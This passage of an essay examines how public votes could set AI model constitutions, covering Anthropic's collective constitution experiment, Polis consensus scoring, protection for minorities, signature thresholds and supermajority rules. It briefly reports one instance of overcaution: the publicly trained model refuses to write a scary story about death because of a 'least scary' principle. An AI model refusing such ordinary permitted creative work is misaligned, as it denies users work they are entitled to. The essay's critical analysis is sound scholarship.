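According to Huang and colleagues, the statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights failed for lack of consensus between the groups. So did the opposite statement, that the AI should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither side could impose its view, so the constitution doesn't address the question. Other statements failed because they were unpopular, including one that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion and another that it should be an ordained minister.

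Minorities depended heavily on the sympathy of other participants, as two cases show. Participants in both opinion groups agreed with three similar statements that AI should be understanding toward people with disabilities and accessible to them, so people with disabilities did not need a group of their own. The researchers merged these statements into one principle. By contrast, none of the public's 75 principles mentions people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds, while Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending them. One of the organizers' seed statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but all the voters were American, so people outside the West had no vote.

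### How the trained models compared

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "public" model used the new text, and the "standard" model used Anthropic's. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time, which the researchers also tested for reference. All three are far weaker than current models, but comparing the public and standard models is still informative.

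| | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The public and standard models performed about equally well on the two capability tests. People also compared the models' answers side by side, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models, and their choices were used to calculate Elo scores. The difference in helpfulness was within the margin of error. The standard model led by 22 points in harmlessness, which means that people would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant. They had reported no significant difference in an earlier blog post.

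The clearest gain was on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when the given information cannot settle a question. The public model was less biased than the standard one in all nine categories, including age, religion, nationality and race. Huang and colleagues describe the overall difference as clear but small. The improvement was largest for disability and physical appearance. They suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but it does not account for the result for physical appearance, which no principle in the public constitution mentions.

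OpinionQA, the test of political representativeness, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the public model more often declining to give an opinion, probably because its constitution stresses impartiality. A model that declines to answer doesn't resemble any of the groups surveyed, so the drop does not mean that the public constitution served people badly. Both models were still somewhat closer to liberals than to conservatives.

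A popular principle can still impose on people. For example, the public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the standard model told one. Most people who voted for that principle presumably weren't thinking of horror fans, who are unlikely to form a group on a map of opinions about AI.

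None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions, or whether members of the smaller group were happier with the public model. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which they later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. The experiment shows that a model trained on a text chosen across groups can be usable and slightly less biased, but it provides no direct evidence that the people who would otherwise have been outvoted noticed any benefit.

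### How the number of groups changes the score

Each additional group multiplies the score by another factor below 1, so the score falls even if nobody changes their mind.

| Number of groups | Score if 80% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 94% |

A cut-off that suits two groups nearly requires unanimity when there are five. Organizers could avoid this by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three and so on. This gives 0.80 in every row of the middle column, but no such correction can fix badly drawn groups.

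The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. It also describes k-means as old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find, though easy to interpret. Polis cannot report more than five groups, however varied the participants are. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that outsiders cannot reproduce the exported groups from the votes alone, because Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each round from the results of the last. Gelauff recommends that organizers run their own analysis once voting is over. This seems like a minimum requirement for a process that gives each group something like a veto.

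The score protects a small minority only if Polis places it in its own group. Suppose that 50 of the thousand participants cannot comfortably read the standard language. All 50 reject a proposed rule, and 94% of the other 950 support it. If Polis divides the participants into two groups of 500, with all 50 in one of them, that group's support falls only to about 85%, and the rule scores 0.80, well above the experiment's cut-off. If the 50 were a third group, the rule would score 0.02. The same votes can therefore lead to adoption or overwhelming rejection, depending on how the algorithm groups participants, and the grouping does not depend on who the rule affects.

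Racial minorities in the experiment were in this position. The researchers neither sampled by race nor broke down the votes by demographic group, so the published analysis cannot show whether, for example, most Black participants opposed a principle that passed. They may well have supported all 75 principles, but a process meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority should include a way to check.

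Polis offers a partial remedy. Gelauff describes "meta-statements", such as "I currently own a cat", which participants answer alongside the ordinary statements as a simple demographic survey. An organizer could include "I speak a dialect at home", calculate agreement among those who say yes, and include that figure as another factor in the product. The organizer would have to think of the group beforehand and trust people's answers, and some people may have good reasons not to reveal that they belong to a minority. Proportional vetoes protect any group that is large enough, even if nobody has named it in advance.

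Making the groups equal in size would not solve the problem either. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) points out that k-means often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers. It proposes cutting the map into equal slices, like a pizza, to form discussion groups of six or seven people. That makes sense for discussion, but in a vote with a few large slices, it would again group a small minority with its neighbors.

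### Was it rule by the majority?

Caputo (2026) makes the most direct criticism of the experiment in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares AI models to judges. Caputo argues that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even when its users had voted against them. Caputo adds in a footnote that the two groups disagreed sharply and that the majority prevailed on a number of divisive statements.

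This misdescribes how the researchers chose the principles. The larger group may have won the raw vote on divisive statements, but raw totals did not decide what went into the constitution. Caputo's footnote names two statements on which the groups strongly disagreed, one about marginalized communities and one about the collective good, and neither is in the public constitution. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller would have had about 76% of the overall vote and still missed inclusion by a wide margin.

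If anything, the method gave minorities too much power to block statements. A statement supported by everyone in the smaller group and 70% of the larger group would score 0.70 and fail, even though about four in five participants, and a clear majority of each group, supported it.

The same example supports Caputo on one point. Views held by only one group, whether the larger or the smaller, could not get into the constitution, however strongly its members felt. But the model still has to respond when the text doesn't cover an issue. Caputo argues in the same footnote that models trained by deep learning are to some extent inevitably majoritarian, because they express the majority view in their training data. If he is right, leaving out both groups' principles still gives the majority part of what it wanted. A minority that wants the model to change is in much the same position as the young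 foreigners in Switzerland who needed an amendment to get easier naturalization and could not win enough cantons.

Caputo's charge also applies to having one text govern everybody, which no selection method can fix. One of the essay's alternatives is "personal alignment", in which people set the values of the AI they use themselves. This would work well for the language rule, because giving a dialect speaker answers in dialect doesn't affect other users. It works less well for rules that protect third parties. For example, the public constitution includes a rule favoring responses that are unlikely to be useful for scams, and the people who would switch it off are the scammers it is meant to restrain.

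Caputo also suggests that jury deliberations might counteract majoritarianism, and gives more attention to a method based on cases. Researchers at the University of Washington began with questions from an online legal advice forum and had legal experts discuss how an AI should respond. They noted which facts changed the experts' minds, such as a person's age, and used a language model to write variations of each case with those facts altered. Members of the public then judged the AI's responses. The hope is that people who disagree about principles will often agree about particular cases, much as judges do. (Caputo has since begun working with this team.)

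This could well reduce the number of disagreements. The participants who split over individual liberty and the common good might agree on what the model should tell a teenager who wants to quit school. The case method changes what people vote on, but where they still disagree, it needs a rule for combining their judgments, such as simple majority, a double majority or group-aware consensus. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the method to train a language model.

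### Community Models and other later uses

The Collective Intelligence Project has since turned the experiment into a tool that other groups can use. The project's *Community Models* describes a web-based "Collective Constitution Creator", where community members propose principles for an AI model and vote on them through Polis. Group-aware consensus then determines the principles, as in 2023, and the approach can work with any open-source model.

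The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists the resulting models, including one from the Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms. Others come from Civis, for analyzing policy consultations, and from Google's Jigsaw, which works on technology and democracy. The Second Life model is the most interesting for minority protection because formerly incarcerated people would be a tiny share of a national sample and almost certainly not get an opinion group of their own. In their own process they are the whole electorate, so they can adopt rules that a national vote would never consider.

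This is closer to federalism than to a double majority. It gives a minority a place to govern itself, as the Swiss cantons did for Catholic conservatives. Like a canton, a community can contain minorities of its own. It may also be too small for Polis, which Small and colleagues say needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements to work.

Some researchers also question using bridging scores for this purpose. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that selecting for consensus can erase minority voices and that bridging methods typically offer no guarantee against this. They favor choosing statements proportionally, so that every large enough group with a shared view gets some representation. Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) on a nationally representative sample, in which participants felt better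 represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis. That trial tested summaries of opinion, which can include several conflicting views. Conflicting views are harder to accommodate in rules for a model, because the model cannot answer both in the standard language and in dialect.

Community models can avoid that conflict, but only for people who can choose their model. A dialect community could write its own constitution and have an assistant that answers in dialect at home. But if the local tax office's assistant is built on the national constitution, it will still answer community members in the standard language.

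## Signature thresholds: who can put a rule to the vote

Minorities governed by a shared text, such as the one behind the tax office's assistant, need a way to get their concerns onto the ballot. A signature threshold can give them one, because any group that finds enough supporters can put its question to a general vote, even if the organizers would rather avoid it. The group also doesn't need an algorithm to identify it first.

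### Proposing a rule and challenging one

Swiss citizens can propose a change to the constitution through a popular initiative, which needs 100,000 valid signatures within 18 months. They can challenge a decision that parliament has already taken, usually a new law, through an optional referendum, which needs 50,000 signatures within 100 days of the decision's publication. Eight cantons acting together can also demand a referendum, which has happened only once. Switzerland has roughly 5.6 million voters, so an initiative needs signatures from about 1.8% of them and a referendum about 0.9%. Because both thresholds are fixed numbers, they get easier to reach as the population grows. They were last raised in 1977, six years after women got the vote.

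A referendum suits a group that wants to block a decision by parliament. It needs only a popular majority, and voters overturned parliament's decision in 26 of the 85 optional referendums held between 1981 and November 2014. In those cases parliament had misjudged what the majority wanted. A group with a minority view will usually lose the vote, but it may gain something beforehand, because legislators have a reason to consult any group that could plausibly collect 50,000 signatures.

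An initiative suits a group that needs a change. Most initiatives fail, but their backers get a national vote and have their arguments included in the government's official explanation. The Swiss Federal Assembly's Political Rights Act (1976) also requires that explanation to consider "the opinions of significant minorities". Under the Act, an initiative's committee can withdraw it until the government sets a date for the vote, but nobody can withdraw a referendum request. A small group can therefore offer to drop its initiative in return for part of what it wants.

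People who want to restrict minorities can use the same right. The bans on minarets and face coverings both reached the ballot as initiatives. Only eligible voters can sign, so the young foreigners who wanted easier naturalization could not have launched an initiative.

### When the dialect speakers can force a vote

Suppose the developer has adopted the standard-language rule, and a petition with enough signatures forces a vote on it. Of the thousand participants, 180 dialect speakers in group B and 35 members of group A oppose the rule. If only opponents sign, group B can force a vote alone at any threshold up to 180. At thresholds from 181 to 215, it also needs signatures from group A, and above 215 it cannot force a vote even with them.

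These limits fall sharply if the petitioners can reach only a tenth of each group. They would find 18 opponents in group B and three or four in group A.

| Signatures needed | Everyone reachable | A tenth of each group reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the Swiss share for a referendum) | Group B alone | Group B alone |
| 18 (the Swiss share for an initiative) | Group B alone | Group B alone, if all 18 sign |
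| 20 | Group B alone | Group B needs allies |
| 50 | Group B alone | Shut out |
| 200 | Group B needs allies | Shut out |
| 250 | Shut out | Shut out |

The last column is more realistic, because finding supporters is most of the work. *Signature fraud shocks Switzerland* (Rutz, 2025) reports that Swiss volunteers now collect 10 to 15 signatures an hour on the street, down from 20 to 30. At that rate, 50,000 signatures take between 3,300 and 5,000 hours, or at least 33 hours a day over the 100 days. A threshold of 0.9% is therefore low only for groups that are already organized.

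A group that can force a vote may also still lose it. The dialect speakers would lose by 785 to 215 again unless 286 of the rule's supporters changed their minds, or the petition triggered a stricter kind of vote, as Northern Ireland's petition of concern does. A right to propose rules would help them more. Their proposal that the assistant should answer dialect in dialect had 520 supporters, including 260 outside the group. It would pass under a simple majority, but nobody would know that if the organizers never put it on the ballot.

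### Facebook's governance votes

The closest precedent on a technology platform is Facebook, which gave its users something like an optional referendum from 2009 to 2012. In February 2009, users protested against new terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights over their content. Facebook withdrew the terms and set up a system under which it would hold a vote on any later proposed change that more than 7,000 people commented on. The result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

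| Vote | Participants | Needed for a binding result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 60 million | Majority for the new terms, which Facebook adopted |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% for the old terms, but Facebook adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88% for the old terms, but Facebook adopted the new ones |

After the first vote, a Facebook lawyer said the company would lower the 30% threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. It was still 30% three years later. ITPro also quotes researchers who had called the vote "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism without giving users any control. Turnout in the June 2012 vote was about 0.04%, based on figures in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

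The last vote was partly about the voting system itself, because the proposed changes would take away users' power to vote on policy (*Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*, 2012). The Daily Dot reports that the changes drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered the vote. Users voted 589,141 to 79,731 to keep the existing rules. Writing for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) pointed out that the company had publicized the vote by email and in news feeds, and that less than 1% of users had taken part. Facebook adopted the changes, which ended the voting.

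Facebook had set the trigger at 0.0007% of its billion users and the quorum at 30%, more than 40,000 times as high. A tiny group could start a vote, but meeting the quorum would have required about 450 times the record turnout. The researchers' suspicion looks justified in hindsight, though incompetence would explain the gap nearly as well.

Facebook had a reasonable objection to being bound by the vote, since the 668,872 people who voted were self-selected and made up less than a thousandth of its users. But a quorum was a poor answer to this. A random sample of a few thousand users would have given Facebook a better idea of what its users wanted, and nobody could have dismissed the result for low turnout.

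### How a turnout quorum can help or hurt a minority

A country might be able to meet a 30% turnout quorum. Switzerland has no quorum, but its turnout averaged 47.1% between 2011 and 2024, according to gfs.bern's *1st SRG trend survey on the federal vote of June 14th 2026* (2026). A quorum also changes how people vote, because opponents can sometimes defeat a proposal by staying home.

Suppose the language rule needs a turnout of 500 out of 1,000, and 60% of its 785 supporters vote, which is 471 people. The rule fails if all its opponents stay home, but passes if 29 or more of them vote no, because their votes complete the quorum. The quorum gives this minority a veto that it can use only by not voting, and that it loses if at least 500 supporters vote.

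The same quorum works against the dialect speakers when they want a change. Their proposal for replies in dialect has 520 supporters. If the 480 opponents stay home, 500 of those supporters, or 96%, have to vote to meet the quorum. In Italy, a June 2025 referendum on cutting the residence period foreigners need for citizenship from ten years to five failed because of low turnout. About 65% of voters said yes, but turnout was around 30% and the law required more than half. Several government politicians had encouraged people not to vote.

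An approval quorum requires a minimum number of yes votes, whatever the turnout, so opponents gain nothing by boycotting the vote. In Berlin, for example, a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, and the yes votes must come from at least a quarter of eligible voters. The quorum still applies only to changes, so it mostly protects people who are happy with the default behavior.

### Requiring signatures from several places

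Some petition systems also require supporters to be spread across a territory. A European Citizens' Initiative needs a million signatures within 12 months, about 0.2% of the EU's population. At least seven of the 27 member states must also reach a national minimum, which is currently 4,320 in Malta and 69,120 in Germany. A successful petition obliges the European Commission to consider the proposal and explain what it will do, but it does not lead to a popular vote.

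The spread requirement keeps one large country from setting the agenda for the rest, but it makes it harder for a minority that lives in one place to qualify. A campaign by the Szekler National Council, which seeks autonomy for a Hungarian-speaking region of Romania, had more than a million signatures by May 2020 but had not reached the minimum in the required seven countries. It met the requirement only after the EU extended deadlines because of the pandemic. Minority SafePack, a campaign for national and linguistic minorities across Europe, had partner organizations in many countries and reached the minimum in 11, but the Commission declined to propose any new laws.

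In the running example, suppose a petition needs 20 signatures, including at least three from each of three regions, and petitioners can reach a tenth of the participants. If the dialect speakers are spread evenly across all five regions, petitioners can reach about four opponents in each, which is just enough. If the dialect speakers all live in one region, petitioners will find 18 opponents there and perhaps one in each of the others, so they will fail the regional requirement. This is the reverse of the regional double majority, which gave scattered minorities no protection. Requiring signatures from several opinion groups would create the same difficulty for any minority that forms its own group.

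### Paid collectors and forged signatures

A committee with too few volunteers can pay a company to collect signatures, which might help small groups that have money. In September 2024 the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* reported that commercial collectors were suspected of forging signatures on a large scale. One company had offered a campaign 10,000 signatures at 4.50 francs each, according to a report on KELO. The 100,000 signatures needed for an initiative would cost 450,000 francs at that price.

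The forgers exploited a gap in the checks. The Federal Chancellery's guide *Eidg. Volksbegehren* explains that municipalities check whether each person is on the electoral register and has given the right details. They don't compare the signature with a specimen, because the register doesn't contain any. Anyone with a list of names, addresses and birth dates therefore has a good chance of getting a forgery through.

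It is harder to say how much this mattered. Suspicion fell on about a dozen initiatives. Swissinfo's *‘Signatures scam’ reveals cracks in Swiss system* quotes a professional signature checker who says that one in three entries from commercial collections were forged, but that is one person's experience. Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures* reports that the Chancellery filed its third criminal complaint in January 2025, over about 21,000 signatures on five initiatives, and that municipalities had already rejected most of those signatures. The Star's *Swiss investigate alleged referendum fraud* (2024) reports the Chancellery's view that forgeries were not the main reason any vote took place.

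Neuchâtel banned paid signature collection in 2021, but the federal government overturned the ban two years later. In September 2026 the Council of States decided against a national ban, as Kleinschmidt (2026) reports in *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*. Some reformers would prefer to pay collectors by the hour, which would at least remove the incentive to make up signatories.

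The authorities have tightened their checks instead, which has also burdened honest signers. Since October 2025 the Chancellery has strictly enforced an old requirement that people write their own names by hand. It used to accept forms that a relative had filled in. It argues that forgery is easier, and harder to spot, when somebody else has written everything except the signature. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland cracks down on fake referendum signatures*, Daniel Graf of the Foundation for Direct Democracy complains that the change targets ordinary citizens and not the companies.

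By November 2026 the government considered its measures effective. But *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»* (Bernet, 2026) reports a foundation's estimate that in one year officials struck out about 10,000 signatures they would previously have accepted. A fraud check can also unintentionally exclude a minority. The article notes that the boxes on the forms are too narrow for people whose disability makes writing difficult. The law lets people who cannot write ask another voter to fill in the form, but that doesn't obviously cover someone who can write, but only slowly and badly.

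Large campaigns can absorb such losses. The committees behind two referendums in autumn 2026, on the minimum wage and nuclear power, each needed 50,000 signatures and reported more than 100,000 and 130,000, according to *Gemeinden geschont* (Urech, 2026). Other campaigns have no such margin. In October 2026, an initiative to make solar installations easier to approve failed because too many of its signatures were invalid (Swissinfo, *Invalid signatures halt Swiss vote to ease solar power plant rules*, 2026).

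### Electronic signatures and fake participants

Electronic collection would make it cheaper to find supporters who live far apart, which would help scattered minorities most. It could also tie each signature to a verified identity. The canton of St. Gallen has put a platform online and planned its first trials for 2026, according to Netzwoche's *St. Galler E-Collecting-Plattform geht online* (2024).

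In a federal consultation to which only five people contributed, participants discussed whether to record which collector had obtained each electronic signature. According to a summary by the Bundeskanzlei (2026), this could reveal suspicious patterns but might also undermine secrecy in small municipalities. The same concern would apply if a few dialect speakers signed a petition in a consultation where everybody could guess who they were.

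An AI company has a more basic problem, because it has no electoral register. Public consultations without one have already received more fake comments than real ones. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments to the US telecommunications regulator on net neutrality were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, had an early language model write 1,001 comments on a health program in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Current models would make such comments much easier to produce.

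Fake accounts are a bigger risk for signature thresholds than for votes. Nine fake accounts would hardly affect a vote among a thousand people, but they could force a referendum if the threshold were the same share of people as in Switzerland. Someone could use them to repeatedly put proposals against a minority on the ballot, and the minority would have to campaign against each one.

One remedy is proof of personhood, a way for participants to show that they are real people who have not already signed, ideally without revealing who they are. It can rely on government documents, biometric scans or people who vouch for each other. Every method excludes some people, such as those without papers or those with good reasons not to hand over biometric data, and the people excluded are more likely than most to belong to a minority. Proof of personhood also does not stop a real person from selling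 a signature or submitting text written by a model.

An organizer can avoid much of this by inviting a random sample, as long as the recruitment company checks identities. But invited participants are strangers to each other and can't go out and look for supporters, so they would have to petition inside the tool by signing each other's proposals.

### Too many proposals

Low signature thresholds can put more initiatives on the ballot than voters can sensibly consider. Gubman (2026) argues in *Democratic Capacity for Sustainability* that this has happened in California, where voters often face over a dozen initiatives in one election, many of them technical or poorly thought through. She contrasts California with German states, which have higher thresholds and also turnout requirements.

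The threshold is probably only part of the explanation. Qualifying a new law for the California ballot takes signatures equal to 5% of the votes in the last election for governor, or about 2% of eligible voters, which is slightly more than a Swiss initiative needs. Money matters too, and Gubman stresses how exposed the process is to narrow, well-funded interests. A higher threshold would not necessarily keep those interests out, because they can pay to collect more signatures, but it would stop a minority that relies on volunteers.

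The organizers of an AI consultation could instead limit how many proposals each person may sign. If every participant has one signature and a proposal needs 18, a thousand people can put at most 55 proposals on the ballot, or 111 if the threshold is nine. With a threshold of 18, the 180 dialect speakers who oppose the language rule could qualify up to ten proposals of their own, and no majority could prevent it. But a person who belongs to several minorities would have to choose which one to sign for. Allowing two or three signatures each would ease that problem but make the ballot longer.

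### Who controls the ballot in an AI consultation

In the 2023 experiment, any participant could propose a statement, but the organizers wrote the first ones and moderators screened the rest. This is the opposite of the Swiss arrangement, where a proposal needs 100,000 signatures and officials have little power to refuse it.

The Chancellery can correct an initiative's misleading title and check that its forms follow the law. Under the Political Rights Act, parliament can declare an initiative invalid if it combines unrelated subjects, mixes a general request with finished legal text, or violates mandatory international law. Moderators in an AI consultation need more freedom, at least to remove duplicates and abuse. But they can easily mistake a minority's complaint for an irrelevant one. A moderator who speaks the standard language may see a statement about dialect as a minor variation on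 "the AI should be easy to understand". Merging the two would remove the dispute from the ballot.

Participants could use a signature threshold to appeal the rejection of a statement. The organizers would publish each non-abusive statement they rejected, with a reason, and restore any that nine of the thousand participants signed. Swiss officials already have to state on the form why they rejected a signature, and the signer can challenge the decision in court.

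The equivalent for a text a developer has already adopted would be an optional referendum for users. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers one, so no number of signatures from the public obliges either company to put a rule to a vote.

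## Supermajority thresholds and what applies when no rule passes

If a developer agreed to hold binding votes, the simplest way to protect minorities would be to require more than a simple majority to pass a rule. A supermajority threshold needs no regional boundaries, no map of opinion groups and no data on who speaks a dialect. It gives a veto to any group that is large enough, wherever its members live. But it makes every rule harder to adopt, including the rules that minorities want, and some default has to govern the model's behavior until a rule passes.

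### What a threshold guarantees

At a two-thirds threshold, only a group of more than one third of the voters can block a proposal on its own. If all thousand participants vote, a proposal needs 667 yes votes, so 334 people can block it. The table applies several thresholds to the standard-language rule and to the dialect speakers' proposal that the assistant should answer in dialect when addressed in dialect.

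| Threshold | Yes votes needed | No votes that block | Standard-language rule (785 yes) | Replies in dialect (520 yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 501 | 500 | Adopted | Adopted |
| 60% | 600 | 401 | Adopted | Rejected |
| Two thirds | 667 | 334 | Adopted | Rejected |
| 75% | 750 | 251 | Adopted | Rejected |
| 80% | 800 | 201 | Rejected | Rejected |

Under a two-thirds threshold, the 300 dialect speakers could not block the rule alone. Even if all of them voted no, they would need 34 more no votes from group A. Group A contains 35 opponents of the rule, so they would succeed with one vote to spare. At an 80% threshold, the 215 actual opponents can block the rule, but the 180 dialect speakers among them still need 21 no votes from group A.

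The 50 participants who cannot comfortably read the standard language are too few to block a rule on their own under any of these thresholds. Giving them a veto would require a threshold above 95%, which would also let any other 50 participants block any rule.

### What a minority veto costs

Any departure from simple majority gives up one of May's conditions. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, show that which condition is lost depends on what happens when no option reaches the threshold. The usual supermajority rule breaks neutrality because one option is the default and wins unless the other gets two thirds.

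In the symmetrical version, an option needs two thirds of the vote to win, and there is no decision if no option reaches that threshold. This treats the options alike but violates positive responsiveness, because after a 500–500 tie, 166 people can switch to the same side without producing a decision.

No rule for a yes-or-no vote can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike and always produce a result, as Goodin and List prove formally. Suppose any 400 people out of 1,000 can veto a yes. If the rule treats both options alike, any 400 people can also veto a no. If 600 people vote yes and 400 vote no, each side vetoes the other and there is no result, even though yes leads by 200 votes. The organizers can only force a result by removing one of the vetoes, which favors one of the options.

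To avoid such deadlocks, the number of people needed to veto a yes and the number needed to veto a no must add up to at least the whole electorate. If 334 people in an electorate of 1,000 can block a new rule, it therefore takes at least 666 to remove the default. Protecting the people who oppose a new rule thus makes it harder for others to change the default.

### When simple majority serves voters best

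The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed in 1969 that, under certain conditions, simple majority gives each voter the best chance of being on the winning side. Simple majority always picks the larger side, so no other rule can give more people the outcome they voted for on average. Someone who didn't know which voter they would be should therefore choose simple majority.

Dialect speakers know which voters they are. Goodin and List explain that the result holds when there are no factions, so that any two people are as likely to vote against each other as together. It also assumes that an unwanted rule is no worse for its opponents than missing out on a wanted rule is for its supporters.

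Dropping the assumption of equal stakes gives a rough way to choose a threshold. Suppose a rule harms each opponent *c* times as much as it benefits each supporter. It does more good than harm if the yes votes outnumber the no votes by more than *c* to 1, which means a share of yes votes above:

*c* ÷ (*c* + 1)

If a rule harms each opponent twice as much as it benefits each supporter, the threshold should be two thirds. If the harm is four times the benefit, it should be 80%. The language rule has about 3.7 supporters for each opponent, so it does more harm than good if each opponent loses more than 3.7 times what each supporter gains. That is plausible, since the rule changes very little for people who already write in the standard language. The ratio of harm to benefit varies from rule to rule, but organizers usually set one threshold for all of them.

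### Cycles among several options

Supermajorities have another justification when voters choose among several options. For example, the language rule could have three versions: always use the standard language, match the user's dialect, or ask the user which to use. Three equally large groups might rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Standard | Match | Ask |
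| Group 2 | Match | Ask | Standard |
| Group 3 | Ask | Standard | Match |

Two thirds of participants prefer "standard" to "match", two thirds prefer "match" to "ask", and two thirds prefer "ask" to "standard". Social choice theorists call this a cycle. Whichever option the organizers adopt, most participants prefer another.

With *m* options, a threshold above (*m* − 1)/*m* makes cycles impossible. Suppose there were a cycle in which each of *m* options beat the next with more than that share of the vote. Fewer than 1/*m* of the voters would disagree with each of the *m* results, so at least one voter would agree with all of them. That person would prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and so on back to the first, which no consistent ranking allows. MacIver (2017) points out that rotating one ranking, as in the table, produces a cycle at exactly (*m* − 1)/*m*, so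 any lower threshold would allow cycles.

To keep votes from cycling back to a wording they had already replaced, the organizers would need a threshold above 80% with five rival wordings and above 90% with ten. At that level hardly any wording could win enough votes to replace another, so they would avoid cycles mainly because the wording would almost never change.

The required threshold also rises with the number of issues on which options differ. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes a 1979 result by the economist Joseph Greenberg, who treated each option as a point in a space with one dimension per issue. To guarantee that some option is stable with *n* issues, the threshold must be at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is two thirds for two issues and three quarters for three. Constitutions and corporate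 charters rarely set thresholds above 70%.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) found conditions under which, with a 64% threshold, no challenger can defeat the average of all voters' preferred positions, however many issues there are. A challenger wins the votes of people whose preferred positions are closer to it than to the average. These people all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the average lies on the other. If opinions form a single mass, the challenger's side can hold at most 1 − 1/*e* of the voters, or about 63%. If voters are spread evenly over a triangle, the limit is five ninths.

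The result assumes that people prefer whatever is closest to their own position, and that opinions fill a region without gaps or separate clusters. These assumptions are reasonable for some questions, but minorities most need protection where the assumptions fail. Suppose 700 people want only the standard language and 300 want only dialect. The mean is a mixture of 70% standard language and 30% dialect, and the 700 would vote to replace it with the standard language alone. They make up 70% of voters, which is more than 64%, so the mixture is not stable.

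### The case for a high threshold

A supermajority makes most sense when a cohesive group has distinctive interests and too few votes to defend them. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023) gives a further reason for caution in binding referendums on constitutional questions. The results are hard to reverse and leave the losing side with nothing, whereas the losers of an election can form an opposition and try again in a few years. A higher threshold at least gives the losers of a referendum evidence of broad agreement, and so a reason to accept the result.

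Only part of this applies to AI. A vote on a single rule is all-or-nothing, but a developer can rewrite its model specification whenever it likes, so it can correct a mistake. Irreversibility is a stronger reason for a high threshold if the developer promises not to change adopted rules for years.

Qvortrup and Trueblood also think that arguing after a vote about what counts as a majority is far more dangerous than missing a threshold everybody knew beforehand. An AI consultation could easily set its threshold before the vote. The 2023 experiment did not, since its 0.723 cut-off depended on the scores that statements received.

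Another argument treats the threshold as a standard of proof, as in a jury trial. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, both equally likely beforehand, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. By Goodin and List's formula, a lead of eight votes then makes the winning side more than 95% likely to be right, however many people vote, so a result of 504 to 496 would be enough. The argument therefore gives little support to a two-thirds threshold in a large consultation. Voters often share the same mistakes, which is a reason to require a bigger lead, but if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the wrong answer will pass at any threshold.

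### Who benefits when change is difficult

In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg calls supermajority rules a blunt instrument because they cannot ensure that only vulnerable minorities get protection. Any large enough group can veto a change, and powerful groups can use that veto to stop redistribution or new rights. Schwartzberg's main example is the US Senate filibuster, which opponents used to obstruct civil rights legislation. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes the filibuster as protecting the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights.

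As with the double majority, people who need a new protective rule have to meet the same threshold as everybody else. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, passed Congress with well over the required two thirds. It then needed ratification by 38 states and got 35. By Schwartzberg's count, it fell short by seven votes in three state senates.

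A case from British Columbia is closer to an AI consultation. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens, chosen almost at random, spent months studying the province's electoral system and proposed a more proportional one. The government required 60% of the popular vote and a majority in 60% of the districts for it to pass. In May 2005 the proposal won 77 of 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so the old system stayed, although most voters had rejected it. Qvortrup and Trueblood consider such situations manageable. That may be true for the province as a whole, but supporters of small parties had to keep voting under rules that put them at a disadvantage.

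The same bias can affect public services. Gubman blames a crisis in public transportation funding on California's requirement that a supermajority of voters give approval. Such a crisis is harder on people who depend on buses than on people who never use them.

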